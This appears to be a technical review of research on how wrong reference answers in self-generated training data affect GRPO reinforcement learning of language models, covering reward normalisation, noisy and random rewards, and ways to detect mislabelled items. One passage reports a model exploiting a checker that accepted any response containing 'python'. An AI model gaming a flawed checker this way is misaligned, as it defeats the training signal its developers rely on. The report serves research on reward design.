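The +2.65 for a single 15 is so large partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The reward is only 0.875 above the mean, but dividing that difference by 0.331 triples it. A single match gets even more in larger groups, +3.87 among 16 rollouts and +7.94 among 64.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that this division gives too much weight to questions on which nearly all rollouts earn the same reward. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the group mean from the reward without dividing the result. The one rollout that answered 15 then gets +0.875, and each of the other seven gets −0.125.

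*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes GRPO as putting the most emphasis on prompts that are almost decided. That is true of the largest individual advantages, but it isn't true of the update as a whole. In a group with one match, seven rollouts have small advantages. By Bay and Yearick's formula, the size of GRPO's update is proportional to σ, which is largest for an even split. Without the division it is proportional to σ²:

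| Matches among eight rollouts | GRPO (σ) | Dr. GRPO (σ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.331 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0.433 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.484 | 0.234 |

A higher learning rate can offset Dr. GRPO's smaller updates, so the useful comparison is between items under the same method. Suppose two items have the same eight rollouts, but one has the correct reference answer, 12, which five rollouts match, and the other has the wrong answer, 15, which one rollout matches. Ignoring differences in s₊ − s₋, the wrong item's update is 68% as large as the correct item's under GRPO and 47% as large under Dr. GRPO. Dropping the division by the standard deviation thus weakens the update from a wrong answer that few rollouts match, relative to the update from a correct item that the solver gets right about half the time.

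Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards could have mattered in *TTRL*, which used GRPO. If the winning answer made up 29% of responses on each correctly labelled problem and 9% on each wrongly labelled one, the wrongly labelled problems would together have contributed about 9% more to the update than the correctly labelled ones. Without the division, they would have contributed about 30% less. These calculations ignore the direction of the updates, and scattered mistakes may partly cancel each other out while correct solutions reinforce each other.

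Dividing by σ also seems to matter less in practice than the most extreme examples suggest. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured the factor 1/σ over five GRPO training runs with groups of eight. On steps where the rewards differed, the factor averaged 2.84 for prompts classed as unlearnable and 2.43 for easy ones, a difference of about 17%.

Dr. GRPO can't turn a harmful update into a helpful one. Rad and colleagues note that without the division, the average advantages are wJ and −(1 − w)J, so their signs still depend on J. Dr. GRPO also doesn't weaken a mistake that half the rollouts share. Such a mistake produces a larger update than a correctly labelled item that the solver gets right seven times out of eight, by a factor of 1.5 under GRPO and 2.3 under Dr. GRPO.

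Dropping the division also weakens the update on hard questions whose reference answers are correct. If only one rollout in eight reaches the correct answer, it gets the same +2.65 as the lone 15, and dropping the division shrinks both advantages. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 prompts, each reduced to a single probability of success. GRPO raised the average solve rate on the hardest quarter to 0.99, while Dr. GRPO raised it to 0.88.

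Dividing by the standard deviation has less support from experiments with real models. Liu and colleagues found that Dr. GRPO, which removes the division, kept reasoning performance about the same and produced shorter wrong responses, although it also removes a separate adjustment for response length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and found that the division generally made the final results worse. Neither experiment was designed to test wrong reference answers, which make a rare match more likely to be a mistake.

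## How much harm do wrong reference answers do over a training run?

Published estimates of the harm range from almost none to complete collapse, partly because the experiments introduced different kinds of errors. Some researchers assigned rewards at random, some flipped the rewards on part of the data, and some trained on wrong answers that a model had given. Most wrong answers in self-generated data are also a model's mistakes, so the last kind of experiment is the most relevant.

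### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or no connection to correctness. On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition-style problems, the model gained 21.4 points from random rewards and 24.1 points from wrong reference answers. It gained 29.1 points from correct reference answers, only 5 more than from wrong ones.

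J is zero for random rewards, so the model shouldn't learn anything from them. Shao and colleagues trace the gain to GRPO's limit on how far one update can move the model. If the limit is a 20% change in a token's probability, a token at 0.9 can't fall below 0.72, but the limit never stops it from rising, because a 20% increase would take it past 1. For a token at 0.02, the limits are 0.016 and 0.024, which leave equal room in both directions. Random rewards push each token up about as often as down, so the tokens the model already favours become more likely over time. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to reason in the style of code, and on this account random rewards strengthened that habit.

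If so, training mostly brought out an ability the model already had, and a prompt can do much the same. On their project page, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same researchers report that what they call a spurious prompt improves the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to the baselines in this and similar work. They think a trained model should at least beat the untrained model's score with a standard prompt that includes a few worked examples.

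*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that the model had seen the benchmark before. Gupta and Joshi cite its main evidence, which is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct only 3.8%. On newly generated calculation problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards, but training was unstable with random or incorrect rewards, and performance collapsed quickly with inverted rewards.

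Memory may not be the whole explanation either. According to Gupta and Joshi, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that random rewards improved models outside the Qwen family, and that the bias from GRPO's limit was too small to explain the gains. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the questions with strings of random tokens. The results of random-reward training depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a math problem came before those tokens, so some of the useful information must have come from the prompt.

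The cause is still in dispute, but in each of these explanations the useful information comes from the model or the prompt. The 24.1-point gain is therefore weak evidence that a model can learn mathematics from wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi also note that random rewards did little to improve Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse.

Zhang and colleagues also tried random rewards in PasoDoble, ignoring the proposer's answers and giving each of the solver's responses a 1 or a 0 with equal probability. The solver, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, averaged 24.63 on six mathematics benchmarks before this training. Its average rose to 38.27 with the proposer's answers but fell to 0.75 with random rewards. In a second version, where responses without an answer box always earned 0 and the rest earned random rewards, it reached 32.18.

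Zhang and colleagues conclude that the proposer's answers help a great deal, and the gap between 32.18 and 38.27 supports this. But 32.18 is still 7.55 points above the starting score, which is more than half of PasoDoble's full gain of 13.64. So a solver can improve considerably without any information about which answers are correct, as long as the reward keeps its answers in the right format. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the proposer's answers, because the proposer's reward depends on the solver's pass rate and so became random too.

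A rising benchmark score is poor evidence that the reference answers were good. To measure the harm from wrong answers, researchers have to compare the trained model with one trained on correct answers to the same questions.

### Flipped rewards

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped the rewards on a share of the questions, so that wrong responses earned the reward meant for correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that with 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without flips. At 50% it learned nothing, as theory predicts, because the flipped and unflipped questions cancel out and the average J is zero.

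The rise from 4.82% probably overstates how much mathematics the model learned. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen base models score far worse without worked examples in the prompt, so part of the rise may come from learning how to present an answer. The 3.83-point gap between the two trained models is a better measure of harm, but it doesn't apply to every model, because Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of questions flipped.

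Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, did a similar experiment with Python problems. Each time a question came up, they flipped the test results of the whole group of rollouts with probability p. Without flips, Qwen3 8B averaged 0.890 on the validation problems. It stayed within one percentage point of that score up to p = 0.2, lost 2.0 points at 0.3, and did much worse from 0.4 upward. Some of these differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At p = 0.2, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

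Flipping a whole group does little damage because it exactly reverses the advantages. In the example with five correct rollouts out of eight, each correct rollout would get −0.77 instead of +0.77, and each wrong one +1.29 instead of −1.29. If A is the advantage without flips, the average over many encounters is

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

With p = 0.2, the average push is 60% as strong as before, but it still points in the right direction.

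Flipping the rewards of individual rollouts is more harmful than flipping those of whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of individual rollouts, Qwen3 8B peaked at 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they flipped 10% of whole groups and 0.900 without flips. One likely reason is that single flips create updates where there should be none. If all eight rollouts in a group are correct, flipping the whole group leaves eight equal rewards and no update, while flipping one reward gives that correct rollout an advantage of −2.65.

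These flips all differ from a wrong reference answer in two ways. A flipped question rewards every wrong response, whereas a wrong reference answer rewards one particular mistake. Plesner and colleagues also redraw the flips each time a question comes up, so the next pass through the data will usually undo a bad update. A wrong reference answer stays the same, so if it gives 15 as the number of divisors of 72, the model is rewarded for answering 15 on every pass. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their controlled experiments don't cover a checker with persistent blind spots.

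### How much random errors slow learning

Rad and colleagues predict that random errors change how fast a model learns but not the final result, as long as J is above zero. With correct rewards, the share of wrong solutions to a question eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is the training time. If some correct responses earn a 0 by chance, the share shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. Reducing the share to a hundredth of its value then takes about 100 times as much training, instead of 10 times as much.

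Developers stop training long before such limits matter, so a delay in learning can look like a permanent loss. Gupta and Joshi collect some examples. In the programming experiments by Rad and colleagues, the model solved 20.8% of problems after training with correct rewards. With J at 0.3, it solved 16.0% when most errors were correct programs marked wrong, and 14.6% when most were wrong programs marked correct. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes and measured losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from random flips. They also left out GRPO's usual limit on update size, and restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test.

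### Training on a model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang tested the claim that wrong reference answers do little harm. They used the supposedly wrong answers that Shao and colleagues had collected from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, after removing the ones that were actually correct.

They used GPT-5 Pro to find answers missing from the key, and GPT-5 to check for equivalent answers that a program had missed. They inspected samples of 100 and revised GPT-5's instructions until they found no errors in a new sample. In all, 16.4% of the "wrong" answers were correct. Removing them left 12,769 problems, each with an answer that was almost certainly wrong.

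They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems for three passes. It scored lower than the same model trained on correct answers, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another American mathematics competition. It also did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box.

Benchmark scores fell further as the share of wrong answers grew. The average loss over five benchmarks was 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were. Zhu and Kang found a loss at every level of error, although a difference of 1.5 points could easily be chance in a single run.

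Wrong answers lowered the MATH-500 score by 5 points in Shao and colleagues' experiment and by 9 in Zhu and Kang's later one. Correct answers hidden in the "wrong" set probably explain only part of this difference. If the loss rises steadily between 10% and 100% wrong answers, making 16.4% of the answers correct would recover only about 1.5 points. Differences in the training setup may account for the rest. They may also explain why training on wrong answers beat rewarding the model for putting its answer in a box by about 10 points in Shao and colleagues' experiment but not in Zhu and Kang's.

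With one attempt per problem, the model trained on wrong answers still scored higher than the untrained model. With more than one attempt, it scored up to 6.1 points lower on pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct), while training on correct answers raised pass@k. So training on wrong answers made the model more consistent but reduced the range of problems it could solve.

The training records suggest that this happened because the wrong answers had come from the same model, which could easily produce them again. Its average reward was about two and a half times as high as in training on correct answers. Its responses became less varied sooner and averaged 932 tokens on AIME problems, compared with 1,343 after training on correct answers. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", in which the model earns high rewards for mistakes it already tends to make, so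 the rewards do little to push it toward other answers.

Random wrong answers did even more damage. When Zhu and Kang used a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 as each reference answer, the model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points lower than it had before training. A random number is usually an inactive error, but some rollouts will match it by luck, and a lone match gets a large advantage even though it is almost always wrong.

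Zhu and Kang also tried five variants of GRPO with half of the reference answers wrong, including Dr. GRPO and DAPO, which discards groups whose rewards are all equal. Another variant corrects the rewards for a known error rate, and the researchers gave it the true rate. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on all the benchmarks, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct answers.

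This failure is unsurprising for the reward correction, which assumes that every question is equally likely to have a wrong reference answer. Even if the program knows that half the answers are wrong, it can't identify which ones. DAPO's filter removes items whose wrong reference answer no rollout matches, but it keeps items where some rollouts match the wrong answer and are rewarded for it.

### Active and inactive errors at different rates

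Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds of error by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems and varying the share of wrong reference answers. The table gives their results for plain GRPO, averaged separately over six mathematics benchmarks and three science and general knowledge benchmarks. Before this training, the model scored 24.8 in mathematics and 27.7 in the other subjects.

| Wrong answers | Correct items left | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
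|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 720 | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 560 | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 400 | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 240 | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 80 | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

Active errors did more harm at every error rate. At rates between 30% and 70%, the difference in mathematics was under 2 points, which could be chance. In the other subjects it was 5 to 8 points, so a test limited to mathematics would miss much of the damage. With 90% active errors, the model ended up worse than before training.

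Inactive errors also lowered the scores, even though they produce no update, partly because they use up scarce problems. With half the answers wrong, the model can learn from only 400 of the 800 problems. When Yang and colleagues used 4,000 problems with the same share of inactive errors, the mathematics average rose from 36.1 to 40.5.

But the number of correct items can't be the only factor. The larger set had 2,000 of them and still did worse than the small set with 720, which scored 44.5. Inactive errors also take up places in each batch, so at an error rate of 50%, only about half of the rollouts in an update can contribute. Some of the differences may also be chance, since 80 correct items did as well as 400. No run in the comparison had a fully correct key, so we can't tell how much harm the first 10% of errors did.

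On this benchmark set, a model trained with majority-vote answers averaged 36.9 in mathematics. Models trained with half of the reference answers wrong scored close to that, whether the errors were active or inactive.

The harm from active errors takes time to appear. Yang and colleagues found that when half the answers were wrong, the solver at first improved about equally on correctly and wrongly labelled problems. Later it kept improving on the correctly labelled ones but fell behind on the others. Zhu and Kang saw a similar delay. Their model trained on entirely wrong answers peaked at about step 200 and then got worse, while the one trained on correct answers improved until about step 600. A short run can therefore make wrong answers look much less harmful than they are.

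### Why the two sides reach different conclusions

Gupta and Joshi reconcile most of these results by separating random errors from errors that follow the model's own mistakes. Random errors mostly cancel out, so they slow learning. When a wrong reference answer persists and matches a mistake the model already tends to make, every pass rewards that mistake and makes it more likely. This explains how Plesner and colleagues could measure a loss of about a point at error rates where Zhu and Kang saw a lasting loss.

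The reconciliation does not explain why random flips caused Llama-3.1-8B to collapse when theory predicted slower learning, or why some of the losses from persistent errors were small.

Wrong reference answers are also less dangerous than a checker flaw that the model can exploit on every question. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the checker accepted any response containing the word "python". The model learned to exploit this, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. A wrong reference answer, such as 15 for the number of divisors of 72, can't be exploited so widely, because answering 15 earns nothing on most other questions. That probably explains why the model in Zhu and Kang's experiment lost only about 10 points of accuracy even when every reference answer was wrong. Wrong answers that share a cause, such as forgetting to check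 the solutions of a squared equation, could do more damage.

### Collapse in R-Zero

R-Zero combines active errors with questions that change every round. Huang and colleagues found that models of every size they tested improved at first and then got worse. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 48.06, 48.44 and 49.12 on mathematics benchmarks after the first three rounds, then fell to 46.52 after the fourth. The 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first round.

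To test whether falling label accuracy explained the decline, Huang and colleagues compared label accuracy at each model's best checkpoint. It was 70.6% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 48.8% for the four-billion-parameter one. They concluded that no single level of label accuracy triggers the decline, and that wrong answers are probably not its main cause. They suggest that training only on self-generated data may also make a model's output less varied or amplify its biases.

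The published comparison makes the two models look more different than they were. Each figure comes from the last round before a decline, but the items that caused the decline came from the next round. In those rounds, label accuracy was 53.4% for the smaller model and 42.2% for the larger, a gap of about 11 points, which is half the gap in the published comparison. The models still have no common threshold, because the larger one improved after training on items with 48.8% label accuracy, while the smaller one got worse at 53.4%.

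*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tests the cause more directly by comparing training on true answers, on majority-vote answers, and on majority-vote answers with the wrong ones masked. With all the majority-vote answers, performance improved briefly and then deteriorated rapidly. Masking the wrong answers stabilized performance. So wrong answers were the main cause of collapse in that setup, although in R-Zero the changing questions could add other causes.

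Label accuracy could matter a lot without predicting when a model will collapse. Two sets of labels can both be 50% correct even if the mistakes in one are scattered and those in the other are all the same. Models may also differ in how much a good update on one question helps them with the next.

### Larger models and newer benchmarks

Most of this evidence comes from small Qwen models. Gupta and Joshi counted 46 studies that trained a model, and 44 of them used Qwen. Few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. Gains on MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME are also hard to interpret because Qwen2.5-Math was already familiar with those benchmarks. Zhu and Kang partly avoided this problem by including the 2025 AIME and the 2024 AMC, which both appeared after the model's last update.

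They also tested five larger models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on writing database queries. Three of the five were from outside the Qwen family. Each model trained once on 600 original items from BIRD, 62% of which had errors, and once on the corrected versions. Training on the originals gave scores 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. So errors in training data hurt larger models too, although people made these errors, and a model's own mistakes might affect it differently.

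In the experiments that varied the error rate, the researchers chose the questions beforehand. Training a proposer adds another way for wrong answers to do harm, because the proposer's reward depends on how often the solver matches its answers. If the proposer writes an easy question with a slightly wrong answer, the solver's low pass rate can make the question look hard.

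## What do always-wrong and always-correct items reveal?

If none of the solver's eight rollouts matches the proposer's reference answer, that answer may be wrong, like 15 for the number of divisors of 72. The question may also have no single answer, like the one about a triangle with sides 5 and 8, or the item may be sound but too hard for this solver. The solver learns nothing in any of these cases, because all eight rewards are equal. But the cause matters for the proposer, because a system that rewards hard questions could end up rewarding wrong answers.

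### How often a never-matched answer is wrong

When the solver never matches a reference answer, the probability that the answer is wrong depends on what share of all reference answers are wrong, and on how often the solver fails to match wrong answers and right ones. In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 items have a wrong reference answer, including the unanswerable questions, for which no answer is right. The solver fails in all eight attempts to match 70% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones.

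| Result of eight attempts | Answer wrong | Answer right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No match | 280 | 90 | 76% |
| At least one match | 120 | 510 | 19% |
| All items | 400 | 600 | 40% |

The chance that a reference answer is wrong rises from 40% to 76% when the item's pass rate is zero, and falls to 19% when at least one attempt matches the reference. A pass rate of zero is useful evidence but a poor test on its own, because discarding all 370 never-matched items would lose 90 sound ones and leave 120 wrong answers in the training set.

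The 15% is close to the 14.7% reported in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), where a base model failed to solve 823 of 5,584 training problems in any of eight samples. The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition problems. A proposer that earns more for harder questions would probably raise that share.

The starting share of wrong answers matters even more. If only 1% of the answers were wrong, the same rates of 70% and 15% would give 7 wrong and about 149 right answers among the never-matched items, so fewer than 5% of those answers would be wrong.

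In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) drew 2,000 competition problems from a public collection, after dropping every problem on which the collection's model-written solution disagreed with the answer key. Qwen3-1.7B failed 147 of them on all 64 attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much stronger model, reached the reference answer on 136 of those 147. Unless it repeated errors in the key, at most 11 of the 147 reference answers (7.5%) were wrong. Zhu and Han treat problems that a model always fails as the most informative and build a training method around them. Favoring these problems makes sense for a screened set, but it would be a bad policy for a proposer that often gets its own answers wrong.

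Retrying with a stronger model is one way to tell hard items from wrong ones. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which presents a model for science and mathematics problems, did this after finding errors in its answer keys. A large open model attempted each question once and matched the key on about 80% of them. It then made four more attempts at each of the rest, and any match was enough to accept the item, which added another 8%. The extra attempts recover hard items, but they also let in wrong reference answers that the stronger model sometimes gives. If it makes the same mistake as the key 20% of the time, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five attempts will match.

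A faulty checker can also produce a pass rate of zero. *TinyV* (2025) traced most of a widely used checker's wrong rejections to differences in language, especially where the reference answer or the response contained words. A checker that can't match "12 divisors" with 12 will reject all eight rollouts, however easy the question is.

The other fault is a response-length limit that cuts off some rollouts before they reach an answer. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), raising the limit for one model from about 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of problems classed as hard from 33.1% to 10.6%. Unfinished rollouts are easy to count, and a group made up mostly of them provides little evidence about whether the reference answer is correct.

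### PasoDoble's measurements

When Zhang and colleagues compared the answers of PasoDoble's proposer with GPT-5 mini's, they also sorted the items by pass rate.

| Pass rate | Share of proposer-written answers that matched GPT-5 mini's |
|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | 30.65% |
| Above 0.2 but below 1 | 72.98% |
| Exactly 1 | 90.17% |

With six attempts per question, the lowest band includes items with one match as well as items with none, so it doesn't isolate the items the solver always gets wrong. Items with no match are probably even less accurate than the band as a whole.

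These figures fit the invented example fairly well. In a related analysis, also with six attempts, Zhang and colleagues found that requiring more than one match kept about half of the pairs, and about 80% of those were correct. If the other half, the low band, were 30.65% correct, it would have held roughly 78% of all the wrong answers and 28% of the right ones. Overall accuracy would then be about 55%, within the 50% to 58.72% range they measured during training.

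GPT-5 mini also makes mistakes, probably more often on the questions the solver fails. If it solved only 80% of the questions in the lowest band, the true accuracy there would be about 38% instead of 30.65%, assuming it never repeated the proposer's mistakes. That would narrow the gap between the bands but not close it. GPT-5 mini's errors could explain the whole difference between the lowest and middle bands only if it were less than half as reliable on the low-band questions as on the middle-band ones.

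PasoDoble trains the solver only on items in the middle band. By this measure, 27% of those items have wrong reference answers. All of these errors are active, because the solver gave the same wrong answer in at least two of six attempts. Dropping items with a low pass rate therefore removes many wrong answers but leaves the ones that the solver already tends to give.

### Items the solver always gets right

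Reference answers are most reliable on items where the solver matches them every time. A wrong reference answer can reach a pass rate of 1 only if the solver makes exactly the proposer's mistake in every attempt. A solver that makes that mistake half the time has about a 1.6% chance of matching the wrong answer in all six attempts. If the reference answer is correct and the solver reaches it 90% of the time, the chance of six matches is 53%.

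The 90.17% falls short of 100% partly because the proposer and the solver share some mistakes. A match is stronger evidence that the answer is correct when the proposer had information that the solver lacks. For example, if the proposer multiplies two primes to get 1,961 and the solver factors 1,961 into the same two primes, they have reached the same result by different methods.

Systems often discard always-correct items together with always-wrong ones, since neither kind changes the solver. But an always-wrong item may well have a wrong reference answer, while an always-correct item usually has a right one and is just too easy to teach the solver anything. For example, "What is 6 × 7?" is an accurate item but useless for training a model that can already multiply. Penalizing the proposer for such items as if they were errors would discourage it from producing its most accurate items.

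Some items are always correct because the question reveals the answer. *Search Self-play* (2025), a system for training models that use a search engine, removes any question that contains its own answer, along with very short questions and questions that the proposer wrote without searching.

A high pass rate is also weaker evidence that the reference answer is correct when the question gives that answer away. If asked, "The number 72 has 15 positive divisors. How many positive divisors does it have?", the solver could easily give the wrong answer, 15, in all eight attempts. Matching the reference answer would show only that the solver can copy a number from the question.

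### Eight attempts and a changing solver

A pass rate from eight attempts is a rough estimate. A solver that gets an item right 20% of the time still has a 0.8⁸, or about 17%, chance of missing it eight times in a row. Likewise, an item that it gets right 80% of the time will look always correct about 17% of the time. At the usual 95% level, zero matches in eight attempts is compatible with a true pass rate as high as 31%.

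The problem is worse for harder items. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) considers an item that a model solves in 5% of attempts. The model would almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts, but about two-thirds of groups of eight attempts would contain no success.

More attempts help, since 64 failures in a row lower the upper limit on the solver's success rate from 31% to about 5%. Even so, when Zhu and Han gave their 147 unsolved problems fresh sets of eight attempts, the model succeeded at least once in 2.2% of those sets. Extra attempts also make a single match less informative. If the reference answer is wrong and the solver gives that same answer 3% of the time, the chance of at least one match is 22% with eight rollouts and 86% with 64. With many rollouts, the number of matches is therefore more informative than whether there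 was one.

The pass rate also depends on the solver. In *MagicBeanStalk*, two models attempted the same 15,470 problems, and 32.3% fell into a different group (never, sometimes or always solved) for one model than for the other. Training changes the solver too, so a pass rate stored several rounds ago may no longer be accurate.

How these changes affect the inference depends on the proposer. In the invented example, if training cut the share of right answers that the solver never matches from 15% to 5%, the never-matched items would include 280 wrong answers and only 30 right ones, so a never-matched answer would be wrong 90% of the time. But if the proposer responded with much harder questions and the share rose from 15% to 40%, the never-matched items would include 240 right answers, and the probability would fall to 54%.

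The solver may also learn the proposer's mistakes. If the share of wrong answers it never matches fell from 70% to 40%, a pass rate of zero would identify only 160 of the 400 wrong answers, down from 280. A rising pass rate is therefore weak evidence that an item was sound from the start.

Zhu and Han followed their 147 problems through 1,200 steps of ordinary GRPO training. The share that the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose to about 24% by step 300 or 400 and then levelled off. Waiting for the model to improve would therefore have left more than three quarters of these problems unsolved, although nearly all of them had correct reference answers.

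### When the solver's vote supplies the answer

With majority-vote answers, the solver is compared only with itself, so none of these inferences applies directly. The agreement rate is lowest when every rollout gives a different answer. With eight rollouts, at most one of those answers to a well-posed question can be right, so breaking the tie at random has at most a one-in-eight chance of picking a correct answer. Huang and colleagues interpret very low agreement as a sign that the question is ambiguous or badly posed, or that the vote is unreliable. It can also mean that a well-posed question is too hard for the solver.

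Full agreement means that either all eight rollouts are right or all eight are wrong, and the vote can't show which. One question in *TRUER* (2026), a study of correcting majority-vote rewards, asks for the smallest integer x at which √(x − 1)/(x − 2) is defined. The square root requires x to be at least 1, and the denominator rules out only 2, so the answer is 1. A common mistake is to answer 3, as if x had to be greater than 2. The rollouts from the model trained on plain majority votes were unanimously wrong on this question.

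How far to trust agreement among a model's answers depends on how often its mistakes coincide. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 responses from Qwen2.5-3B to each question in MATH-500. Frequent answers were mostly correct, rare ones were mostly wrong, and those in between could be either. Strong agreement is therefore good evidence that an answer is correct when the question is well-posed and moderately difficult.

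The most common answer is weaker evidence of the correct one on harder questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which it was wrong on 25.85% of MATH-500 questions but 73.33% of 2024 AIME questions.

The results in *Tempo-Zero* (2026), which trains models on questions about videos, are worse than MATH-500 would suggest. Its correct answers come from running a program, which makes it possible to check how often a vote among rollouts would have been wrong. The vote would have been wrong in 52.5% of 7,420 groups. In 14.8% of all groups, all eight rollouts chose the same wrong option, and in 26.3% at least one rollout was right but lost the vote. Rollouts agree more easily when they choose from a few options than when they calculate a number, so these percentages may not apply to ordinary mathematics questions.

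The agreement rate also doesn't reflect how the remaining answers are distributed. Suppose six of twelve rollouts answer 1/169 to the question about drawing two aces and five answer 1/221. On another question, six rollouts agree and the other six give six different answers. The agreement rate is 0.5 for both questions, but the first split suggests two readings of the question or one common mistake. The second looks more like a hard question with scattered errors.

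*Learning What to Practice* uses this difference by requiring the winning answer to have at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up. The question about the aces would fail that test and the other would pass. Adding the rule during training raised the accuracy of the solver's later votes from 72% to 75% on a shared set of 200 questions. The rule makes sense, but a gain of six questions is little direct evidence for it.

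### An older rule from supervised learning

Researchers used a model's failures to find labelling errors well before anyone trained models on self-generated questions. In *Dataset Cartography* (2020), Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues trained a language model to choose among a few fixed labels and recorded the probability it gave each example's assigned label after every pass through the data. Many of the examples whose labels kept a low probability throughout turned out to be mislabelled.

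To test the idea, they changed 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of common-sense questions with two options each. After retraining, the model gave the changed labels noticeably lower probabilities. They then used these probabilities to build a simple error detector, ran it on the original data and relabelled a sample of examples by hand. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. In SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, the figures were 76% and 4%.

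When a model fails an item, the label may be wrong, or the item may be hard but useful for training. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the third of WinoGrande that was hardest to learn, and it scored 77.9% on the validation set, compared with 73.3% for a random third. The hardest third gave the better result even though it included many of the labeling errors.

In supervised training, a wrong label keeps producing a large loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, so a popular remedy is to train only on examples with a small loss. In GRPO, however, a small loss often means that the rollouts were all correct or all wrong, so there was nothing to learn. Yang and colleagues tried the remedy with half of the reference answers wrong and active. The average mathematics score was 18.1, worse than before training, compared with 35.5 for plain GRPO and 34.8 for choosing items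 at random.

The other change is the source of the wrong labels. WinoGrande's human labellers made mistakes that the model had no particular tendency to repeat. A wrong majority-vote answer is already the solver's most common answer, so it will be among the easiest labels to learn. Looking for errors among the answers a model never learns can therefore find a proposer's isolated mistakes, but not wrong majority votes.

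### When the rollouts agree on a different answer

A proposer-written answer has an advantage over one chosen by vote because the solver's most common answer can differ from it. The distribution of the solver's answers is also more informative than the pass rate alone. Suppose the reference answer is 15 and none of eight rollouts matches it. If the rollouts end in eight different numbers, the solver probably can't do the problem. If seven end in 12 and one in 10, the solver is mostly consistent, and the proposer has probably made a mistake.

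To illustrate how much this can help with more invented numbers, suppose that among the 370 never-matched items in the earlier example, at least seven rollouts agree on a rival answer for half of the items with wrong reference answers and a tenth of those with right ones. That gives 140 wrong items and 9 right ones, so an item with a strong rival has a wrong reference answer 94% of the time. Without a strong rival, there are 140 wrong items and 81 right ones, so the reference answer is wrong 63% of the time. Scattered failures make difficulty a more likely explanation, but when wrong reference answers are this common, the item's reference answer is still more likely to be wrong than right. Rollouts can also scatter because the question is missing information.

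The rival answer can be a common mistake. If the proposer gives 3 as the sum of the real solutions of √(x + 6) = x, and seven rollouts fail to discard the extraneous solution −2 and answer 1, the rule will mark a correct reference answer as wrong. This is most likely on questions that invite a common mistake, which are often the ones worth practising. A faulty checker can also mistake a matching answer for a rival. If the reference answer is 1/2 and all eight rollouts answer 0.5, a program that compares text will count eight votes against the reference, so it has to recognize equivalent forms before it counts.

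Online Label Refinement, a method by Yang and colleagues, uses rival answers to correct reference answers. It tracks the solver's most common answer to each question over several passes through the data. This answer replaces the reference answer if its share of the rollouts has been rising and it has also been the most common answer over the item's history. Suppose the reference answer is 15, and the share of rollouts ending in 12 goes from 3/8 to 4/8, 4/8, 5/8 and 6/8 over five passes. The average rise is about 0.09 per pass, above the threshold of 0.05 that worked best in most of their tests, so 12 would replace 15.

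When half of the reference answers were wrong and active, the most common answer was correct more than 90% of the time on items that met both conditions and less than 70% of the time on the rest. Dropping either condition lowered the accuracy of the selected answers by about 20 points.

The average mathematics score rose from 35.5 to 41.9 with these active errors and from 36.1 to 44.9 with inactive ones. The 44.9 is about what plain GRPO achieved with only 10% of the answers wrong. The method helped much less when 90% of the answers were active errors, raising the score from 21.7 to 25.1. At that error rate, the solver had few correct items from which to learn better answers.

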